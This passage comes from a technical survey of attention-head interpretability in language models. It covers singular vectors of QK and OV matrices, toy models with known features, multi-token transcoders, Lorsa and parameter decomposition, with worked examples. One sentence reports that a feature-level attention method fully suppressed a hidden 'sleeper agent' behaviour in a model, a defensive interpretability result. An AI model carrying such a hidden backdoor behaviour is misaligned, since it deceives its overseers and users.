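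The same search found no term that stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. The successes also concern the singular vectors of OV matrices, in a circuit that others had already mapped. They don't explain why a singular vector should match a feature.

### A toy model with known features

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tests whether a head's singular vectors match the features it uses, in a model small enough that the features can be seen. The model has 20 features, each with its own direction in a 10-dimensional token space. Each feature is active in a token with a fixed probability, and each active feature gets a random strength between 0 and 1. The token is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. Training adjusts the directions.

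The model is trained on two tasks. An autoencoder must recover the feature strengths from the token, which favors keeping the features distinguishable. A single attention head must reproduce a target attention pattern, which the researchers set with a table $T$. Entry $T_{ij}$ is the amount added to the target score when feature $i$ is present at full strength in the attending token and feature $j$ in the attended token.

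Without the head, the 20 features formed ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. The researchers then added a head meant to respond when the attending token had feature 0 and the attended token had feature 1. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. Both features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

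Singular vectors also matched the features when there were many of them. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, with target scores falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs ended up along singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target scores. In a smaller run with four pairs, the first left singular vector settled at around step 1,500. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly turned perpendicular to the first. So the match arises partly because the head's weights move toward the features and partly because the features become perpendicular to each other.

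The alignment held across changes to the number of features, the head dimension, the context length, the random seed and the balance between the two jobs. It failed when features were active less than about 4% of the time, because the head was then trained on too few examples of each pair. In a version with RoPE, the singular vectors of the QK matrix at distance zero still matched the features, including one pair whose target score depended on distance.

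One choice in these experiments helps the SVD a lot: the target scores are all different. Suppose that two pairs had the same target of 20, and that the features $w_0,\dots,w_3$ were perpendicular and of length one. Then

$$20\,(w_0w_2^\top + w_1w_3^\top) = 20\,(ac^\top + bd^\top),$$

with $a, b = (w_0 \pm w_1)/\sqrt2$ and $c, d = (w_2 \pm w_3)/\sqrt2$. Both sides are valid SVDs, and only the left one consists of features.

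Nearly equal strengths aren't much better. With strengths of 10.1 and 10, the QK matrix in the basis of the features is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10.1&0\\0&10 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{and a slight change gives}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 10.1&0.1\\0.1&10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This change of about 1% rotates the singular vectors by 32 degrees. The spectra of GPT-2's heads are about as flat as those of random weights, so many neighbouring singular values must be close together. Small changes to the weights can therefore rotate individual singular vectors in the flat part of a spectrum by a large angle, whatever features the head uses.

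### Why singular vectors tilt away from features

The main theorem of Franco and colleagues gives the exact answer for a head that should respond to a single pair. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the features that can occur in the attending token, written as the columns of a matrix $X$, and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ those in the attended token, as the columns of $Y$. If the head should respond to $x_1$ together with $y_1$, training leads to

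$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_X = XX^\top, \quad \Sigma_Y = YY^\top,$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. This matrix has rank one, so its singular vectors point along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$. These are the features multiplied by the inverse of the feature covariance, and in general they differ from the features themselves.

The inverse makes sense if we think of the singular vector as a detector. A good detector $a$ for $x_1$ would have $a\cdot x_1 = 1$ and $a\cdot x_i = 0$ for every other feature. This is often impossible when there are more features than dimensions, and the least-squares solution satisfies $XX^\top a = x_1$, which is the formula above.

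Two correlated features in two dimensions show the tilt. Take $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Then

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\-0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The detector gives 1 for $x_1$ and $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ for $x_2$, as it should. But it is perpendicular to $x_2$ and points 37 degrees away from $x_1$, so someone who mistook the singular vector for the feature would have a direction whose cosine with the feature is only 0.8.

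Three features of length one at 120 degrees to each other have a covariance of 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the detector for $x_1$ points exactly along $x_1$, even though the features still interfere. The singular vectors match the features exactly whenever the covariance is a multiple of the identity. They also match any feature that is perpendicular to all the others, which is the arrangement that training produced in the toy model.

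Folding the gains of a normalisation layer into the weights can change both the singular vectors and whether the features count as evenly spread.

The proof doesn't fully support the informal statement of the theorem. It assumes that the target has the tilted form, the product of the two least-squares detectors, and shows that softmax training preserves this form and recovers only this target. The assumption is needed because the toy model's own target depends on which features are present, and a QK matrix can't always match that exactly. The least-squares argument is a good reason to expect the tilted form, but it isn't part of the proof.

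Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ undoes the tilt. In the example, this turns $(1,-0.75)$ back into $(1,0)$. In a real model, we don't know $\Sigma_X$ because we don't know the features. If features were independent and equally common, the covariance of the token vectors would be proportional to $\Sigma_X$ and could be used in its place. Real features are neither, so using the covariance would give a rough correction.

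### Uneven features and crowded heads

To measure unevenness, Franco and colleagues write $\Sigma_X$ as $\frac{N}{d}(I + E_X)$ and take the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $E_X$. This number is 0 for evenly spread features of length one and 0.6 for the two-feature example. A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment when the number is small, but if both tokens' features are equally uneven, it guarantees nothing above about 0.11. In GPT-2, using sparse autoencoder features in place of the true ones, the number is between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

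They therefore tested uneven features directly. They froze 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along one random direction to reach the unevenness seen in GPT-2, and trained only the head on four pairs. The mean cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75 even when the unevenness was near GPT-2's maximum. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$ improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts.

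A cosine of 0.75 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. It corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, and in ten dimensions a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors. Strong stretching also tilts all the features toward the stretched direction. At an unevenness of 50, a typical feature has a cosine of more than 0.8 with that direction, so one singular vector near it could be the best match for most of the features, which the measure allows. The formula for a single pair predicts an average cosine of only about 0.6 at that unevenness, so something other than one-to-one matching may have raised the score.

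Singular vectors can also fail to match single features when a head has more feature pairs than dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave a head of dimension 5, which has only five singular directions, up to ten feature pairs. The pairs with the highest target scores each got their own singular direction. The pairs with the lowest target scores all shared the direction with the smallest singular value, where the head can't distinguish them and may respond to a feature from one pair combined with a feature from another. If real heads behave like this, most singular vectors would be readable, but the last few would be mixtures.

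Crowding has a different effect when all features are equally important. In the toy task of Lee and colleagues, one head must find the token that shares two hidden codes with the query. The codes have $r_1$ and $r_2$ independent entries, respectively. If the head has at least $r_1 + r_2$ dimensions, each entry gets its own direction. With fewer dimensions, entries of both codes interact throughout, and no majority of them stays separate.

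Lee and colleagues find a code from queries and keys rather than from an SVD of the weights. They collect queries with keys whose first code matches the query and keys whose first code doesn't, keeping the second code the same in both. They average the outer product of query and key over each set and subtract one average from the other. The second code cancels, and an SVD of the difference gives the directions that the first code occupies. This recovers the correct number of dimensions if the head has more dimensions than the codes need. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in the subspaces of both codes moved all the attention from one token to the other.

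This method can find a feature that occupies several dimensions, which no single singular vector can match. However, the researcher must know which feature to look for, and the result depends on that choice. In the toy task, the head had split each code into separate entries, so the "feature" that Lee and colleagues recovered was a group of smaller features.

### Few terms in each score

Researchers can't directly compare a head's singular vectors with the language model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features. But they can test whether only a few of the $r$ terms in the score are large, as they should be if a pair of tokens contains only a few features that matter to the head and each of them lies along a singular vector. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) first reported this pattern in GPT-2 and named it sparse attention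 decomposition.

Franco and colleagues measured how many singular terms account for a head's attention scores at different points in the training of Pythia-160M, a small model with public checkpoints. They used one prompt of the Mary-and-John type and 12 heads that other researchers had linked to the task. Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, they first subtracted from each score the average score of the other tokens in the row. Then they counted the fewest singular terms that add up to at least this difference. Typically 1 to 4 of the 64 terms were enough, and the number fell during training. The number was also small for most heads in GPT-2, over 128 prompts.

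These counts are less striking than they look, because the terms can be negative. If the terms are 3, 2, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 3 and the first term alone reaches it, although each of the others is two-thirds as large. The same happens with noise. The sum of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution typically has a magnitude of about 8, and when it is +8, the largest four or five draws already add up to that.

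A second measure doesn't have this problem. For contributions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ it is

$$S = \frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_k |c_k|\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k c_k^2},$$

which is 1 if all contributions have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. In Pythia, $S$ fell during training, much as it did in the toy model. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, the decline disappeared. So the sparsity comes from particular directions and not from a few large singular values.

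This is the best evidence that singular vectors of trained heads are special. However, a random basis is easy to beat. A basis tilted 30 degrees from the true features would probably beat it too, and so might the directions along which the token vectors vary most. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may match directions that many features share rather than any particular feature.

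A head's sparsity also depends on its function. In GPT-2, Franco and Crovella found that the previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses one singular term, and the inhibition head 8.6 uses the same six or so on most prompts. The duplicate-token head 3.0 uses a broad set, which makes sense because checking whether two tokens are identical means comparing them in every direction. Such a head has no short list of features for its singular vectors to match.

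Scores were also sparse on 256 unrelated text fragments, so the effect isn't limited to sentences about Mary and John. Franco and Crovella also edited the connections between heads. When they subtracted the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the directions a later head was using, GPT-2's preference for the right name nearly always fell. Adding that part a second time raised the preference. The edits were so small that the token vector's cosine similarity with the original usually stayed above 0.999.

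### Small singular values can matter most

In several of the Pythia heads, the largest contributions came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because a term's contribution is $\sigma_k(x\cdot u_k)(y\cdot v_k)$, which depends on how much of the two directions the tokens contain as well as on the singular value. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the toy model, where the most important pair got the largest singular value.

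Suppose a query feature has length 5, a key feature has length 4, and both are perpendicular to everything else. To add 10 to the score when both are present, the head's singular value for this pair must be $10/(5\cdot4) = 0.5$. If both features had length 1, it would have to be 10. The singular value measures how much the head amplifies a pair of directions, so it can be small for features that are already strong in the tokens.

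Dropping a head's smallest singular values can therefore delete the terms that determine where it attends. The same problem occurs on the output side of the inhibition heads, where keeping only the largest term removed almost all of the inhibition. The compression method *SVD-Attention* avoids this problem by also taking into account how much real tokens vary along each direction.

### Several functions in one head

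A head with 64 singular directions could do several unrelated things. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for these separate functions in GPT-2 small by giving every singular direction of every attention and feed-forward matrix a mask value between 0 and 1. They froze the model's weights and trained the masks to turn off as many directions as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original. For OV and feed-forward matrices, they replaced whatever a mask removed with activations from a slightly altered prompt that had a different answer. They used three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, completing a year so that it is later than a given year, and choosing "he" or "she".

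| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy (original model) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8% | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.86 |

Performance on the pronoun task hardly drops when 97% of the directions are removed. Exact match is a strict standard for the later-year task, which has many correct answers, but 0.33 is still far too low for a faithful copy.

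The dials matched the original model more closely than keeping the largest singular values or a random selection did. The experiment shows that a task needs few directions when one may choose them, but neither comparison trains dials in a different basis, so the same could be true of many other bases. Ahmad and colleagues say that they assume, without formal justification, that singular directions are linked to causally relevant subroutines.

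Ahmad and colleagues look most closely at the QK matrix of head 9.6, another mover head. The first singular direction gives the first token of the text a score 20 to 25 times as large as any other. The seventh separates people from actions, with an average contribution of +3.5 for words like "Kevin" and −4.4 for words like "gave". The twenty-eighth gives names higher scores, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" gets 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second, compared with 0.5 for "the". These could plausibly be three functions of one head, but Ahmad and colleagues inferred them from scores on example sentences. They leave it to future work to alter the directions individually and test whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

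The researchers did intervene on the pronoun task, though on OV directions. After "So David is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 should predict "he". They chose the singular directions whose activity differs between male and female names, replaced the activity in each with its average for the other gender, and added the difference to the model's final token vector. This flipped 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the intervention raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times the original strength both were 100%.

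The lopsided result at normal strength suggests that these directions carry most of what makes GPT-2 say "he" but only part of what makes it say "she". The perfect scores at higher strengths are much less informative, because any vector that favours "she" over "he" will make GPT-2 prefer "she" if it is scaled up enough just before the output.

In the pronoun task, a direction with a large singular value also turned out not to matter. This direction, in layer 11, promotes words like "herself" and "her", and its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of any other gender or number direction that Ahmad and colleagues list. Its dial still went to nearly zero. The direction is almost equally active for male and female names (0.755 and 0.774), so it can't help choose between the pronouns.

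### Can anyone describe the directions?

If singular vectors match features, people should be able to say what many of them stand for. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this on a large scale. For each case of a head attending strongly to a token, they listed every combination of an earlier model component and a singular direction of the head. They ranked these by their effect on the attention weight and removed them from the top until the weight fell below a threshold. The removed combinations are the "signals" that caused the attention, and most signals used a single singular direction. (The procedure encourages this, because it stops as soon as the weight is low enough.)

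A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from passages where it was strong. In a separate prompt, a model used the description to tell such passages from random ones. It did better than chance for 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, 50% of 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 31% of 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. The median accuracies were 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders.

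The result is mixed. Beating chance is a weak test, and more than two thirds of the signals in the largest of the three models failed it. The failures don't prove that those directions aren't features, since the descriptions may have been bad. But the trend is discouraging for reading features off the singular vectors of large models. All the signals also came from prompts for the names task.

The signals also changed with the wording of the prompt. When the right name comes second in the sentence, mover head 9.9 receives a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal is missing, and the head relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. The head's combined inputs in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. A list of a head's features made from one kind of sentence is therefore likely to be incomplete.

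These studies compute the SVD of each head separately, although the heads in a layer all read the same tokens. Franco and colleagues mention evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. Separate SVDs produce a copy of such a direction for each head, and each copy must be perpendicular to that head's other singular vectors. Because those other vectors differ between heads, the copies can differ slightly even if the heads respond to exactly the same feature.

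## Decompositions of trained models whose parts cross head boundaries

Decomposing all the heads of a layer together avoids separate copies of a direction that several heads share. For typical weights, though, each term in the shortest exact CP decomposition still belongs to a single head. Researchers therefore allow many more terms than the minimum, accept some error, and choose the terms based on what the model does on text.

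When the weights allow more than one decomposition, the best choice can depend on the text the model processes. The QK matrix $20\,(w_0w_2^\top + w_1w_3^\top)$ has two equally strong feature pairs, so it also has a second SVD built from sums and differences of the features. If the attending token contains only $w_0$ and the attended token only $w_2$, the score is 20. One term supplies all of it when the directions are the features, while the sums and differences need two terms of 10 each. The features are therefore the better choice if we want few active terms per score. But if $w_0$ always occurs together with $w_1$, and $w_2$ with $w_3$, the score is 40, and the sums and differences are better because the term built from the sums supplies all of it, while the features need two terms.

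### Attention superposition

The main reason to look across heads is the attention superposition hypothesis, which says that one attention computation can be spread over several heads and that one head can take part in many computations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case that Adam Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2024, in which five computations shared two heads.

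A smaller example shows how this can work. Head 1 splits its attention equally between a name and a number, and head 2 attends only to the number, so their weights on the two tokens are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Let both heads read the same direction and write along the same direction $w$, head 1 with strength 1 and head 2 with strength $-\tfrac12$. The combined weights are

$$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12) - \tfrac12\,(0,1) = (\tfrac12,\,0).$$

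The direction $w$ now carries information only from the name, although neither head attends only to the name. This is a single rank-one term in the OV tensor, with head loading $(1,-\tfrac12)$.

He and colleagues' evidence from real models includes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also complete acronyms and copy tokens. Each of these heads does several jobs, but the jobs could just as well occupy separate singular directions within the head. The paper also cites features of a layer's output that several heads jointly produce. This fits the hypothesis better, though heads that duplicate each other would also produce such features.

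### Multi-token transcoders

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team describe their attempts to find such computations and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Jermyn and colleagues first tried a replacement layer, an attention layer with many more heads that learns to give the same outputs as the original. The penalty on singular values that favours a separate low-rank head for each association comes from this project. Some of the new heads implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results stayed messy. They mostly blame the training, because scaling to many heads was hard, the loss had many settings, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions. They still think the idea could work.

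Their next method, the multi-token transcoder, keeps the original attention patterns and learns everything else. Each feature $t$ has an encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder, which computes an activation $f_t(x_j)$ from a token and is zero on most tokens. A head loading $m_t$ then mixes the patterns of the original heads, and the mixture moves the activation to other tokens. Finally, a decoder writes it along a direction $w_t$:

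$$y_i = \sum_t \sum_j \Big(\sum_h m_{th}A^h_{ij}\Big)\, f_t(x_j)\, w_t.$$

This is nearly a CP decomposition of the OV tensor. If $W_{OV}^h = \sum_t m_{th}\,v_tw_t^\top$, the layer's output is

$$\sum_h A^hXW_{OV}^h = \sum_t \Big(\sum_h m_{th}A^h\Big)(Xv_t)\,w_t^\top,$$

which is the same formula with $x_j\cdot v_t$ in place of $f_t(x_j)$. The transcoder adds a threshold that switches most terms off. Without it, almost every term would be at least slightly active on every token, and having 100,000 of them would explain nothing.

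Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Many others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it. A single head cannot do this because softmax weights are never negative.

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues restricted every feature to a single head. The restricted version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for the hypothesis. But the ratio would already be 2 if every feature were carried by two heads that attend to different tokens, because the single-head version would need two copies of each feature. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show that heads correct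 each other as in the example with the name and the number.

Features with the same head loading $m$ add up to $m\circ\big(\sum_t v_tw_t^\top\big)$, apart from the threshold. This is one block of a block-term decomposition, and its rank is at most the number of features in the group. The team found such groups for induction, delimiters and code. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, although the team had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. The architecture gives every head the same dimension $r$, but this result gives no evidence that the computations have a preferred dimension.

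Jermyn and colleagues also conclude that the information a feature moves (the OV condition) is probably coupled to where the feature moves it (the QK condition). They trained an encoder purely as a sparse autoencoder, with no information about attention, and then trained a decoder to move its features through single heads. This did somewhat better than an ordinary single-head transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise it did about as well or substantially worse, and its features were harder to interpret. If the two conditions are coupled, decomposing the QK and OV tensors separately can miss structure that appears only when the two decompositions share head loadings.

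A single layer may be too small a unit as well. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer, at the same error. The team chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads, so an average pair of layers may share less.

### Explaining where heads attend

A multi-token transcoder can't explain an attention pattern, since it takes the patterns from the original model. For that, Jermyn and colleagues tried a method they call QK diagonalization. It passes a head's queries $q_i$ through one set of encoders and its keys $k_j$ through another, and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number:

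$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_t f_t(q_i)\,g_t(k_j).$$

Training compares the softmax of these scores with the head's actual attention pattern. In a version that covers all the heads of a layer, a learned weight $m_{ht}$ determines how much feature $t$ adds to the scores of head $h$. This version also has the form of a CP decomposition, but of the QK tensor and with encoders in place of dot products.

A head already splits exactly into $r$ terms, so a new split is useful only if far fewer than $r$ of its terms are active at a time. The team struggled to achieve this with rank-one features while keeping the normalised error at about 0.25 or less. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, however many features it had. Some were quite specific, such as induction on surnames or on syllables in words that start with C or K. In the version for several heads,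 the remaining features tended to cancel, with half raising scores and half lowering them, like the huge opposite terms in the two-term approximations of the counting tensor. The team suspected that rank-one features were too simple and turned to features of higher rank.

Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took a route that doesn't decompose the QK tensor at all. They train sparse autoencoders on the token vectors, write the attending token as $\sum_i a_if_i$ and the attended token as $\sum_j b_jg_j$ (plus a bias and an error), and multiply out:

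$$x\,W_{QK}^h\,y^\top = \sum_{i,j} a_ib_j\,\big(f_i\,W_{QK}^h\,g_j^\top\big) + \cdots$$

The bracket, taken over all heads, is a list of $H$ numbers that measure how strongly this pair of features interacts in each head. Multiplying the QK tensor by the two features gives this list, with no new terms needed. On the output side, the same calculation with $W_{OV}^h$, multiplied by the attention weight and the feature activations, shows which heads carry information from one feature to another. Kamath and colleagues call these numbers head loadings too, but compute them for each connection on each prompt, whereas a multi-token transcoder learns one fixed loading per feature. They considered using multi-token transcoders for this but decided against it because the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

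One of their prompts mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of these heads, roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they also froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the edit.

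This method explains scores, but the competition between tokens in the softmax must be inspected by hand. It also works one prompt at a time, and a head can behave quite differently on broad text than on a specific dataset, according to a Transformer Circuits Thread article about HeadVis, a tool for viewing whole heads. In a related method, Lee and colleagues instead attribute scores to low-rank components that they find by contrasting queries and keys, which also shows how much of a score those components leave unexplained. In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues split attention into contributions from features and use the split to steer models. In one of these models, they completely suppress a hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour.

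### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues got a replacement layer to work. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, swaps an attention layer for one with thousands of small heads. Each small head has a single value direction $v_t$ and a single output direction $w_t$. It has an attention pattern of its own, made by the usual queries, keys and softmax, and its activation on token $i$ is

$$z_{it} = \sum_j A^t_{ij}\,(x_j\cdot v_t).$$

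For each token, Lorsa keeps the $K$ small heads with the largest activations and sums $z_{it}w_t$ over them. It makes this selection after attention has moved information between tokens, whereas a multi-token transcoder switches features off before that step. Lorsa is trained to reproduce the output of the original attention layer, with mean squared error as the loss.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
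|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Distinct sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25M and 18M | 64M and 512M |

In the Pythia decomposition, each group of 64 small heads shares one set of query and key weights of the full head dimension, and therefore one attention pattern. He and colleagues point out that such a group is almost an ordinary head. The important difference is that only the $K$ largest activations are kept. Mixing the value coordinates would change which activations those are, so the sparsity fixes a basis that is arbitrary in an ordinary head.

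He and colleagues would have preferred their small heads to have one-dimensional queries and keys as well. But the error rose sharply when they made the query–key dimension smaller than in the original heads, or used fewer sets of query and key weights than the layer had heads. Anthropic had similar difficulty with rank-one QK features. He and colleagues suggest that induction may need many dimensions simply because it has to match many different tokens.

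Lorsa recovers many heads already found in standard models, including induction heads, name mover heads and copy suppression heads. The conference version adds heads that perform induction on characters within a token. In Llama, three of Lorsa's small heads respond to the first number in the prompt "36+62=", one because it lies between 27 and 43, one because its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one because its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way.

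He and colleagues estimate how much of each small head's output comes from each original head. In Pythia, about half of the small heads come mainly from one original head. For another quarter, two original heads account for 90% of the output, and for the rest it takes three or more. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share that spans several heads as only 25%.) A small induction head for the word "you" is split almost equally between original heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction.

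Lorsa leaves about 11% of the variance of the layer's output unexplained. When the researchers fixed its query and key weights to those of the original heads, it left 12.4% unexplained, compared with 11.2% when they started from the same weights and let training change them. They take this as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original weights don't contain. But the difference is small, and with fixed weights every small head uses the attention pattern of one original head, which suggests that most of Lorsa's accuracy doesn't depend on crossing head boundaries. This needn't contradict Anthropic's factor of 2 to 4, which compares the number of active features at equal error, because a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features needed.

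GPT-4o tested interpretability by writing a description of each small head from examples and using it to predict the head's behaviour on other text. Across 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features of the same size, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no clear difference in 15. The small heads are therefore about as easy to describe as ordinary features, which is decent given that they span many tokens. However, most of the small heads never activate, and early attempts did not find small heads in different layers that work together through their queries and keys.

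### Splitting the weight matrices

Lorsa and the multi-token transcoder both put new weights in place of old ones. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights that the model already has. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply it to a whole language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one "subcomponents" and a remainder. For the concatenated query matrix,

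$$W_Q = \sum_q u_qv_q^\top + E.$$

Here $u_q$ has $d$ entries and is the direction the subcomponent reads from a token. The vector $v_q$ has $Hr$ entries and gives what the subcomponent adds to the queries of all heads, so it need not be confined to one head. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows.

Many such sums exist, and the method selects among them with an ablation test. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the earlier version of the method, calls a subcomponent causally unimportant on a given input if removing any fraction of it, alone or with any other unimportant subcomponents, leaves the model's output unchanged. A separate neural network learns to predict each subcomponent's importance $g$, between 0 and 1, at every token. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by some number between its $g$ and 1, runs the model, and penalises any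 change in its predictions. The earlier method draws these numbers at random. VPD also searches for the numbers that change the predictions most, which is why it is called adversarial. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage subcomponents that matter on many tokens, and keep the remainder small.

Testing all combinations discourages the kind of cancelling terms that spoil some CP approximations. Suppose two subcomponents are $C$ and $-C$. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that removes all unimportant parts together. Removing only one leaves the other uncancelled, so VPD must count both as important wherever $C$ affects the output, and the penalty on importance discourages keeping them.

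Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model themselves. It has 67 million parameters, four layers, a width of 768, and six heads of dimension 128 in each layer, and it uses RoPE. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices. The method used about 10,000 of them in total and an average of 205 per token.

### From subcomponents to CP terms

The subcomponents of the query and key matrices together decompose the QK tensor. Cut $v_q$ into $H$ pieces $v_q^1,\dots,v_q^H$ of length $r$, one for each head, and do the same for the key subcomponents $u_kv_k^\top$. Without the remainders, the matrices of head $h$ are

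$$W_Q^h = \sum_q u_q\,(v_q^h)^\top, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_k u_k\,(v_k^h)^\top.$$

Multiplying them gives

$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q^hW_K^{h\top} = \sum_{q,k}\,(v_q^h\cdot v_k^h)\;u_qu_k^\top.$$

The dot product is one number for each head, while $u_q$ and $u_k$ are the same in all heads. Stacking the heads therefore turns every pair of subcomponents into one CP term:

$$\mathcal{T}_{QK} = \sum_{q,k} m_{qk}\circ u_q\circ u_k, \qquad m_{qk} = \big(v_q^1\cdot v_k^1,\;\dots,\;v_q^H\cdot v_k^H\big).$$

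The query direction is the direction the query subcomponent reads, the key direction is the direction the key subcomponent reads, and the head loading measures how well their outputs match inside each head. Bushnaq and colleagues give the formula for a single head, and the tensor view adds only the step of stacking it over heads.

The toy layer with two heads shows the formula at work. Its concatenated matrices $(e_1|e_2|e_1|e_4)$ and $(e_2|e_3|e_2|e_1)$ split into

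$$W_Q = e_1(1,0,1,0) + e_2(0,1,0,0) + e_4(0,0,0,1), \qquad W_K = e_2(1,0,1,0) + e_3(0,1,0,0) + e_1(0,0,0,1).$$

There are nine pairs. Pairing $e_1(1,0,1,0)$ with $e_2(1,0,1,0)$ gives the loading $(1,1)$, because both pieces are $(1,0)$ in each head. One other pair gives $(1,0)$, another gives $(0,1)$, and the remaining six give zero. The three nonzero pairs are the three terms found earlier, including the one that acts in both heads.

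Changing a head's internal coordinates by $A$ turns $v_q^h$ into $A^\top v_q^h$ and $v_k^h$ into $A^{-1}v_k^h$, which leaves their dot product the same. The loadings are therefore properties of the terms and don't depend on the heads' coordinates, but the lengths of $v_q^h$ and $v_k^h$ do. Bushnaq and colleagues use these lengths in their first evidence for computations spread over heads, which is that most query and key subcomponents have nonzero length in every head. They rightly call this evidence weak. A length of exactly zero would stay zero under any change of basis, but a change of basis may alter how lengths compare between heads.

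The same steps work for values and outputs. A value subcomponent writes to the internal coordinates of all heads, and an output subcomponent reads from them. The dot products of their pieces, one for each head, form the head loading of one term in the OV tensor.

In layer 1, counting from zero, VPD uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs. The sum of these pairs can be rewritten with at most $6\times15 = 90$ terms, each in a single head, by combining all the key directions into one weighted sum for each head and query subcomponent. The only reason to prefer the 720 pairs is how they behave on text.

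It is also a Tucker decomposition with a core of size $6\times15\times48$, whose entries are $v_q^h\cdot v_k^h$. Some VPD subcomponents in this model have several partners, whereas each query dimension in the collaborative heads of Cordonnier and colleagues can have only one key dimension as a partner.

RoPE inserts its rotation between the two pieces, so the loading becomes a function of the distance $\Delta$:

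$$m_{qk,h}(\Delta) = (v_q^h)^\top R_\Delta\,v_k^h.$$

Each pair is still a single CP term at any one distance, but it can act strongly in one head at short range and in another at long range.

### One layer's attention, pair by pair

Attention to the previous token is the clearest case. In layer 1, head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads do the same to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues trace this behaviour in all of these heads to query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. The loading of this pair is high at short distances and low or negative at long ones. When they removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing 316 strongly reduced attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores removed this attention in every head that had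 much of it.

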